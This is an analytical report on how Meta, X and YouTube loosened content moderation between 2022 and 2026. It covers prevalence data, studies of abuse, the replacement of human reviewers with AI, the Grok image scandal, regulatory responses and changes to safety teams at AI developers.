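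The 90% figure, which Particle.news describes as a worldwide reduction, is also hard to reconcile with other reported figures. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram were wrongly flagged in the third quarter, or about 570,000 a day. Before a 90% reduction, the total would have been 5.7 million a day. If those were 10% to 20% of all removals, Meta would have been removing 29 to 57 million items daily, but it had described its removals in December 2024 as "millions". Either the 90% applies only to the United States or Meta counted different things at the two dates.

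Meta's reports don't include recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that its systems catch. In the invented example, the high threshold had a precision of 90%, close to the 91% Meta now reports, but missed half of the rule-breaking posts. Systems with a precision of 91% could miss very few rule-breaking posts or nearly all of them.

### Why the prevalence figures do not form one series

Prevalence is the closest thing to a measure of what Meta missed. On Facebook, the prevalence of one category, "violent and graphic content", was about three times as high in mid-2026 as in late 2024. This category mainly covers gory pictures and videos, and Meta counts threats separately.

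| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how staff label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automated detection |
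| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

The clearest evidence comes from the first half of 2025. Prevalence rose by more than a third in the first quarter, before the reported change in labelling. Meta attributed part of that rise, and all of the next one, to its effort to make fewer mistakes. It then took steps to limit the damage, including better guidance on enforcement. Meta had reason to prefer other explanations, so its admission is stronger evidence than any outside estimate that the January changes exposed users to more of this material.

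The jump in the third quarter is harder to interpret. If better training leads Meta's labellers to recognise more violations, measured prevalence rises even when users see the same content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier rise in violent content to such training. Figures from before and after the third quarter of 2025 are therefore not comparable, and the threefold rise since 2024 does not show that users saw three times as much violating content. Meta could make the figures comparable by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample of views from late 2024.

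In the fourth quarter of 2025, prevalence fell by about a fifth after Meta adjusted its automated detection. This shows how much classifier settings matter, and it supports the idea that looser settings had helped raise prevalence earlier. But by the second quarter of 2026, prevalence had risen by about a third, or 0.05 percentage points, which Meta blamed on unnamed world events. Instagram's figure rose by the same amount over the same period, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Wars and attacks could well cause parallel rises on both services.

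Another change of method could also have affected the figures for the first half of 2026, creating a second break in the series. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. In the same period, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited this fall to large language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but the fall appeared in the first report after the planned change in measurement.

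Bullying changed less. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March, and rose again in the third quarter, when the labelling changed. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that the measure includes only cases that staff can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so it would exclude, for example, a cruel reference to something that happened at school.

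Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. This is a weak reassurance, because the measure no longer counts posts that the narrower rules allow. To measure the effect of the January changes, Meta would have to apply its 2024 rules to posts from 2025, or the new rules to posts from both years.

### Abuse of members of Congress

CCDH took the second of these routes in *Safety Off*, published on 9 June 2026. It collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, covering the six months before and the six months after the change. It then used two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to look for comments that broke Meta's current rules on threats, hateful conduct or bullying. CCDH applied the same rules to both periods so that Meta's narrower definition of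 hate could not hide an increase.

Abusive comments tripled, from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*. But the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the share that were abusive rose much less, from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

| Comments | Before | After | Change in number | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after | Change in rate |
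|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | ×4.2 | 8.2 | 13.6 | ×1.7 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | ×4.3 | 31 | 54 | ×1.7 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | ×2.5 | 71 | 71 | ×1.0 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | ×3.3 | 109 | 139 | ×1.3 |

A comment in the later period was about 1.7 times as likely to contain a threat or hate, and no more likely to contain bullying. CCDH also found that threats against Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. The number of comments grew slightly faster, so these threats fell a little as a share of the total. But the earlier count may have been unusually high because that period included two attempts on his life.

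The totals still matter because a congresswoman who receives four times as many threats is worse off even if she also receives more ordinary comments. Meta's choices probably contributed to the growth in comments too, since it had begun to recommend political posts again and the presidential election fell in the period with fewer comments. CCDH therefore has some reason to blame Meta's changes as a whole for the larger totals. It has less reason to claim, as quoted by WIRED, that the surge in abuse and the fall in enforcement "track one another almost exactly". The rates are a better guide than the totals to the effect of weaker enforcement.

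Even the rates have other possible causes. When Facebook recommends a politician's posts to people who do not follow her, more of her opponents see them, and opponents are more likely to be abusive. The first months of Trump's second term may also have made people angrier. CCDH had no comparison group, such as comments on the same politicians' YouTube videos over the same year, to separate these effects from those of the change in moderation.

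But weaker removal could produce the whole increase without users becoming more abusive, because CCDH could collect only comments that were still online. If Facebook had deleted half of all threats before January and a sixth afterwards, the rate of visible threats would have risen to 1.7 times its earlier level even if users wrote as many threats as before.

#### What 79% accuracy means

CCDH's researchers checked the models' work by hand and found an accuracy of about 79%, according to Ynetnews. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right, so when only about 1% of comments are abusive, a program that flags nothing is about 99% accurate. On that definition, the 79% figure cannot describe the full set of 7.8 million comments. The models flagged about 102,000 of them, or 1.3%, so to be wrong about 21% of the total they would have had to miss more than 1.5 million abusive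 comments.

The researchers more likely checked a sample. If they read flagged comments and agreed with 79% of the flags, the figure measures precision, and about 21,000 of the 102,000 comments were not abusive. If they tested equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments, the models could have missed about two-fifths of the abuse and still scored 79%.

Neither possibility would eliminate the increase. If the models wrongly flagged a constant share of harmless comments, they added the same amount to the rate in both periods, and the true rise was steeper than the table shows. The result would be unreliable only if the models made different mistakes in the two periods, for example because people in 2025 used more heated political language that the models mistook for threats. Precision and recall figures for each period would show whether that happened.

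#### Meta's reply and other outside evidence

Meta replied that it regularly publishes reports on violating content and that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". It told AFP that it could not address CCDH's claims because it had not received the report before publication. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the report, but the company did not comment on them. Many of the comments disappeared from Facebook hours before CCDH published, after at least 11 months online. If Meta deleted them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules.

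Meta's statement and CCDH's results can both be true because Meta measures views across all of Facebook, where comments on 100 politicians' posts are a tiny fraction of the total. Abuse could have risen sharply in those comments without showing in Meta's figure, and CCDH's results cannot establish that it rose across the platform. CCDH is also a campaign group, and its *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse* called on Zuckerberg to restore proactive enforcement before the November 2026 midterm elections.

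The ADL found a similar rise on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress. Antisemitic comments rose from an average of 6.5 a day before the change to 29.9 a day after 4 February 2025, according to *The data makes it undeniable*, a JNS opinion article. These figures, too, are totals, not rates. The article also reports that toxic comments overall increased thirteenfold, far more than antisemitic ones, so a general increase in hostile comments may explain much of the rise.

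Three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, surveyed users. Particle.news' *Meta Policy Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Hate Speech and User Safety Fears* reports that 92% of respondents felt less protected from harmful content since the changes, 66% had seen hateful content, and one in six had experienced gender-based or sexual violence online. Meta declined to comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*.

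The survey records its respondents' experiences but cannot show how common those experiences were. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) gives the sample as 7,000 people, primarily women and LGBTQ people, while *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025) refers to "over 5,000 users". Many respondents belonged to groups that the new rules protected less, so they were well placed to notice a change but did not represent Meta's users as a whole. They also relied on memory to judge what had changed.

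### YouTube's quieter change

YouTube also loosened its moderation, but without announcing it. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told its moderators to leave up some videos that might break its rules, as long as the videos were in the public interest. The Star's reprint of that report, *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), describes the instruction as favouring "freedom of expression" over the risk of harm.

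YouTube had previously removed a video if a quarter or more of it broke the rules, but raised that limit to half, according to Boston University's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation*. A ten-minute discussion of vaccines could thus contain almost five minutes of prohibited claims. TechSpot's *YouTube relaxes moderation rules to allow more controversial content* lists elections, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration and censorship among the subjects considered to be in the public interest. In borderline cases, moderators were to consult a manager before taking a video down.

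YouTube's change resembles Meta's higher thresholds, except that YouTube's threshold applied to human reviewers' judgement and not to a classifier's score. The change left YouTube's published list of prohibited content largely unchanged, so someone comparing the written rules from one year to the next, as PolitiFact and Free Press had done in 2023, would have missed it.

### AI in place of reviewers

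While relaxing their rules, the companies were also replacing human reviewers with software. TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 in a shift towards AI moderation, according to the headline of a news report that Tonneau and colleagues cite. It began trust-and-safety layoffs in February 2025.

In early 2025 Meta was testing large language models trained on its Community Standards and using them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of the review queue. It said the models already outperformed people in some policy areas. In December it announced it would rely less on human review over the next few years. On 19 March 2026 it said it would cut back on the outside firms that supply its moderators, which include Accenture, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. Meta planned to send most of its human review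 requests to language models by the end of the year, according to a report described in MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

There is a good case for the change. Reviewing violent images for hours is harmful work, and in a statement quoted by RTÉ, Meta named repetitive reviews of graphic content as a task for AI. In early tests, the new models found twice as much adult sexual solicitation with 60% fewer errors, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. If that result holds in ordinary use, the models improve both precision and recall, like the better classifier in the earlier example. Meta also said that people would still make high-risk decisions and that AI "doesn't replace human judgment".

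But Meta chose and ran these tests itself, and they covered areas such as solicitation, impersonation and scams. Success in those areas does not show that the models can judge whether a remark about an ethnic minority is an insult, a joke or a quotation. Meta was also under pressure over costs at the time. A week before the announcement, Reuters had reported that the company was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its workforce.

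In July 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's new AI systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts in error and that users could often appeal only through more AI. A second model with similar training is more likely than a human reviewer to repeat the first one's error. By then, the Oversight Board had agreed to conduct its first review of how Meta disables accounts.

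The same concern applies to Meta's plan to measure prevalence with AI. Until now, people have labelled the sample, so they could notice violations that the classifiers missed. If similar models both search for nudity and label the sample, Meta will neither remove nor count the kinds of images that they fail to recognise, and the reported prevalence will be too low. Meta could detect this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the models' labels, and it could publish how often the two disagree.

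## How advertisers, users and regulators responded

Advertisers could withhold money, users could leave, and regulators could demand documents and impose fines. All three tried to change the platforms' behavior. By December 2026 they had won some new protections, mostly for children and against illegal content, but they had not made X or Meta restore what they had cut.

### Advertisers

Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, its last full year before the sale. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. More companies stopped advertising that November, including Apple, Disney and IBM, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and Media Matters published reports for which X later sued it. Musk accused the advertisers of blackmail and told them, with an obscenity, not to advertise.

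Losing half of its advertising revenue cost X far more than any fine it has received. The company responded mainly by controlling where ads appeared. From December 2022 it let advertisers keep their ads away from tweets containing words they chose, and its reduced-reach policy kept ads from running beside tweets it had labeled hateful. These tools address what advertisers chiefly worry about, which is what appears next to their brands, but they leave the hateful posts up. Even an effective boycott can therefore lead to a narrower safeguard than the one the company removed.

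In August 2024 X sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), its parent body the World Federation of Advertisers, and several large advertisers over the boycott, alleging that they had illegally conspired to withhold spending. GARM had written shared definitions of harmful content so that companies could avoid funding such material. The federation denied wrongdoing but closed GARM within days, saying that the case had drained its limited resources. In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission let two of the largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they did not steer clients' money away from publishers for political reasons.

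Some advertisers had begun to return by then. In March 2025, the research firm Emarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow 16.5% that year, to $2.26 billion, its first rise since the sale. That would still be only half of the 2021 figure. Emarketer's analyst suggested that some companies were paying to avoid legal or financial reprisals while Musk was working for Trump. X had continued to cut moderators, so these companies were not returning because it had rehired them.

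Meta's revenue rose 22% to about $201 billion in 2025, the year it loosened its rules. It might have grown faster under the old rules, but there is no visible sign of lost revenue. Meta sells ads to millions of mostly small businesses, so a boycott by famous brands is much less dangerous to it than to X. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies paused their Facebook advertising over hate speech, but the company's revenue still rose 22% that quarter.

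### Users

Mastodon and Bluesky were two of the three main alternatives for users who left X. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, grew from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in the weeks after Twitter's sale, then fell to about 1.8 million by early January 2023. Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, passed 20 million registered accounts in November 2024 and 40 million a year later, though these totals include people who tried the service once and left. The rush to Bluesky in late 2024 also followed the US election, in which Musk had campaigned for Trump, so moderation was only one possible motive.

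Meta's Threads gained the most. It reported 400 million monthly users in August 2025, and in January 2026 the analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 140 million people a day used it on phones, compared with about 125 million for X. But Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, including for people who had moved to Threads for stricter moderation.

X's losses were smaller than these figures might suggest. Its EU user count fell steadily from November 2023, then rose by more than seven million to 102 million between April and June 2025, according to Social Media Today. The count includes visitors who are not logged in, so it doesn't measure how many regular users X had lost. People have a strong reason to stay on a network where their friends, customers or readers are, even if they dislike how the owner runs it.

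Users sometimes rewarded unsafe features by using them heavily. In early January 2026, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. The announcement did not mention that users were flooding the site with requests for Grok, Musk's chatbot, to undress people in photographs (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The engagement figure covers all activity, so it does not show how much of the increase came from the images.

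### Europe: disclosure and a fine

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess their services' risks every year, take steps to reduce them, pay for an outside audit and publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act does not set a minimum number of moderators or prohibit speech that is otherwise legal, so a company may cut its staff and loosen its rules as long as it can show it still manages the risks.

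X's first report under the Act, in autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators. X Corp. had told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that it had 2,356 moderators worldwide in May, so the report was probably counting X's whole moderation workforce and not a European team. By the next report, in spring 2024, the number had fallen by almost 20%, to roughly 1,850, and the moderators covered seven EU languages instead of 11. The Commission formally demanded an explanation, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*. X was still reducing human review a year and a half after the mass layoffs, knowing that it would have to publish the result. The cut could also affect its software, since X trains its classifiers partly on moderators' decisions, according to its *DSA Transparency Report*.

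The numbers are less useful for comparing companies. TikTok reported 6,287 people moderating content for the EU, while Meta gave a worldwide figure of about 15,000 reviewers, according to Social Media Today. The numbers also don't show what moderators achieve. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, found in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* that every large platform had very little capacity in smaller languages. It also could not meaningfully connect the number of illegal hate speech reports with the number of removals in X's April 2025 report.

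The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed a €120 million fine, the first penalty under the Act. The Commission objected that X sold anyone a blue tick that looked like proof of identity, kept a poor public archive of ads, and put barriers in the way of researchers. X had weakened this kind of outside scrutiny in 2023. The decision did not cover how well X removed hateful or illegal posts.

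On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. American political pressure against moderation, previously directed at platforms and universities, now extended to a foreign regulator.

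Meta had to tell the same regulators about its January 2025 changes, but doing so did not oblige it to undo them. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found that Meta's risk report mentioned both a reversal of earlier over-enforcement and the new rules that allowed more derogatory language about immigrants and transgender people.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with illegal content since 17 March 2025 and to protect children from other harmful material since 25 July 2025, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can demand information from a company and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a site.

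In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest platforms handled reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. Five months later it accepted a set of promises from X (Ofcom, 2026). X would review such reports from British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It would also block British users' access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

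Twitter might have met the British 24-hour target before its 2022 cuts, when its median response time to a report of a hateful tweet was 10 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the target is an average and covers only suspected illegal content. An average is usually higher than a median because a few very slow cases raise it.

X met the review target in the first quarter, and Ofcom saw signs that reviews had become faster than earlier in the year. But Ofcom doubted that X was removing illegal content effectively, The News International reported in October in *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same material seemed to be reappearing, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, which also described mixed evidence that X was keeping its promise to work with outside experts. Six days after the warning, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire,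 told members of parliament that X was a good early example of changed behaviour, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Both assessments are defensible, because X had changed how fast it reviewed reports but had not shown that its decisions were better.

Ofcom has had clearer success with age checks. Ofcom (2026) announced that it had fined one pornography provider £730,000 and that the site had introduced age checks. It also found that some X users who had not verified their age could still see pornography, and X changed its systems. Larger questions about moderation take longer to settle. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for moderation data in court and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. On 6 October 2026 Ofcom opened an inquiry into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks from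 illegal content and the risks to children.

The same day, Ofcom's head of online safety described weak points in the regulator's powers in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a site's business only while the site is still breaking the law, and it struggles to collect fines from foreign companies with no British assets. Griffiths suggested a new power to order urgent temporary action, because going to court is slow.

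Australia's law was most useful for getting information. The eSafety Commissioner used its power to compel answers to find out how many safety engineers Twitter had lost. In October 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child sexual abuse, and X lost its court challenges in 2024 and 2025. However, eSafety could not order X to rehire the engineers. Since December 2025 Australia has also required large platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, which protects children by excluding them but does not change moderation for other users.

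### The lawsuits over harm to children

The largest payment came from a case that state attorneys general brought against Meta in an American court. They largely avoided Section 230 immunity by suing over Meta's own conduct instead of its users' posts. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive, hidden what it knew about the harm, and illegally collected data from children under 13.

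Meta settled with the states in August 2026, days into a trial and nearly three years after they first sued. It agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). The maximum equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety* (Bomey, 2026) and *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC News, 2026) also reported the agreement.

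The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* that Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., hide likes on their posts and offer them a feed not personalised by an algorithm. These new protections address the product's design. The settlement did not bring back fact-checking, the old hate speech rules or the lower classifier thresholds, which the states had not sued over.

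### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026 Musk's AI company, xAI, owned X and made Grok, a chatbot with its own account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

According to TechSpot, X prohibited non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation, and said that it removed illegal content and suspended the people who asked Grok for it. These measures work after an image has appeared, and there was little to stop one from appearing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". It also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for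 most of 2025. xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August of that year.

On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Two groups estimated how many of them were sexualised:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) |
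|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to about 8 January |
| Method | One AI model found women, another judged whether the image was sexual, and staff checked a selection | Counted sexual poses, revealing clothing such as swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual, then scaled up with a statistical model |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
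| Estimated total | 1.8 million, women only | 3 million, including men and children |

A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images. The three shares differ mainly because the counts used different definitions, and together they leave little doubt that Grok produced millions of such images. None of the counts establishes how many images showed real people who had not consented.

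The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000, using a total of 4.6 million images given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Sampling error gives that figure a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may have been legal.

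Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. On 8 January X limited image generation on the platform to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images but let subscribers continue making them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the 12th. On 14 January X stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers, in every country, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator followed on 3 February. Authorities in France, India, Brazil and Australia were also investigating.

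X acted within two weeks, before any of these investigations had reached a decision. The public outcry, the national blocks and the threat of fines all came at once, so their effects can't be separated. The speed shows that the fix was technically easy, so X could have restricted the feature before launching it.

The fix was narrower than X's announcement suggested. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. In February Reuters found that Grok often still sexualised people when users told it that those people had not consented. In June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger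 des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which had since taken over xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in a stock market filing.

British law contributed to this gap because it covers images that users share with each other on X, but generally not those that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom (2026) therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. By October the company had blocked pornography in the Grok app for British internet addresses, though users can evade this by hiding their location. Ofcom was then moving towards a decision on X. The Commission had still not decided its case by 3 December, in the week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

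The case is an unusually clear example of a common cause, because one company controlled both possible safeguard layers. If a separate company had made the image generator, X would have been a second layer that could block the pictures or ban the account posting them. But the company that controlled X also profited from Grok's popularity, and its owner had promoted the feature himself.

### What came back, and how fast

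The case for saying that child safety and illegal content recovered while hate speech and misinformation did not looks strong at first:

| Problem | Main pressure | What changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok undressing people on X | Public outcry, blocks, investigations | X banned it on the platform, with gaps elsewhere | 2 weeks from the surge |
| Slow review of illegal hate and terrorist posts on X in Britain | Ofcom | X accepted time limits and met them | 5 months from the start of Ofcom's checks |
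| Blue ticks, ad archive and researcher access on X | European Commission | X agreed a plan to correct them | About 2½ years from the opening of the case |
| Addictive design for teenagers on Meta's apps | US states | Meta agreed to time limits and other controls | Nearly 3 years from the first lawsuit |
| Lawful hate speech and misinformation | Advertisers, users, campaigners | No general return to the earlier rules | |

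Most of these measures continued existing protections or added new ones rather than restoring what had been cut. Meta had not cut back its search for child sexual exploitation in January 2025, and its settlement gave teenagers protections they had never had. The Grok ban closed a gap that xAI had created with a new product. On X, the older problem of child sexual abuse material persisted into 2025. Child safety attracted the most enforcement, but that does not mean every company became good at protecting children.

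Some hate speech is illegal in Britain and the EU, where regulators could at least make X review it faster. But much hate speech is lawful, as is most misinformation, and no regulator could order X or Meta to bring back rules against lawful content. Whether content is illegal therefore predicts the outcome better than the type of harm does. Only advertisers had the power to demand more than the law required, and X gave them tools to protect their own ads.

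Companies also conceded most readily where outsiders could easily check the result. Outsiders can see whether a platform has an age check, and they can calculate its average response time if they have the data. It is much harder to verify whether moderators make the right decision about a hateful post, which helps to explain how X could meet Ofcom's deadlines while the same material reappeared. Ofcom plans its own large-scale tests of how well X and other platforms remove illegal content after learning of it. Those tests could show whether faster reviews have better protected British users.

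## Changes to safety teams and commitments at AI developers, 2022 to 2026

The layoffs that shrank the platforms' moderation staff in 2022 and 2023 also eliminated several teams that studied the ethics of AI. Since then, few of the changes to safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have come from layoffs. OpenAI has repeatedly split up or merged its safety teams, and both companies have loosened written safety promises. In the second half of 2026, both also slowed the training of new models in order to work on safety.

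| Date | Company | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2022 | Meta | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team | Reorganisation |
| Nov 2022 | Twitter | Closed its machine-learning ethics group | Staff cut |
| Early 2023 | Microsoft | Closed its Ethics and Society team | Staff cut, with some transfers |
| Mar 2023 | Amazon | Laid off Twitch's AI ethics unit | Staff cut |
| Nov 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team | Reorganisation |
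| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team | Resignations, then reorganisation |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its AGI Readiness team | Resignation and reorganisation |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a risky model | Loosened commitment |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Added stronger filters against weapons misuse | Strengthening |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Mission Alignment team | Reorganisation |
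| Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Researchers quit publicly | Resignations |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of rivals | Loosened commitment |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | Merged safety with research as its head of safety systems left | Reorganisation and resignation |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | Divided the Preparedness team's work by subject | Reorganisation, partly disputed |
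| Jul–Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training and extended monitoring | Strengthening |
| Aug 2026 | Google | Moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind | Reorganisation |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators access like that of employees | Strengthening |
| Oct 2026 | Meta | Let go staff hired from Virtue AI | Staff cut |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Fired three safety researchers | Dismissal |
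| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed training and paused general releases | Strengthening |

A reorganisation here means that most of the staff stayed but the company closed their team or changed whom they reported to. Such a change can help or harm safety work, and the label covers both cases. The table omits the limits on Grok's image editing because they belong in the discussion of regulators.

### AI ethics teams in the platform layoffs

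Within a week of taking over Twitter, Musk closed its machine-learning ethics group, which looked for bias in the company's algorithms. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that, according to former employees, the group had been working on political bias and its research could have helped platforms avoid penalising particular viewpoints unfairly. The researchers knew what Musk intended and hurried to publish months of work before he arrived. Their research was close to Musk's own complaint about Twitter, so by closing the group he lost people who could have tested that complaint.

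Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which advised product teams on how to apply the company's AI principles, during a round of about 10,000 layoffs. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to seven. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the principles.

The Microsoft case has unusually direct evidence of a motive. In a leaked recording, executives told the team that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing the whole company to put OpenAI's technology into products as fast as possible. Microsoft said publicly that it wanted responsible-AI work to happen inside product and design teams, and that "hundreds" of employees still worked on AI ethics. Both explanations may be true, because a company in a hurry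 has a reason to prefer advisers in product teams over a central group that can ask it to wait.

Meta gave the same explanation for breaking up two teams. In September 2022, before its mass layoffs, it disbanded a Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, and later said that most of them were still at the company. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, moving some members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quoted a spokesperson as saying this would "bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies". Business Insider had already described the team as a "shell" with little autonomy after an earlier restructuring, so it was no longer working well when Meta split it up.

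The Financial Times also reported in March 2023 that Google had cut responsible-AI jobs. Google called the claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in those teams. Neither gave a number, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI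 had never supplied the promised 20%. If so, the company had failed to keep its commitment well before it dissolved the team.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and the team's members moved elsewhere. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He also said he wanted more freedom to publish, so his departure was less clearly a protest than Leike's.

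OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people in September 2024, mainly to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. It dissolved the team in February 2026, described the change as routine, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". Losing this team probably mattered much less to the safety of OpenAI's models than losing Superalignment, which did technical research.

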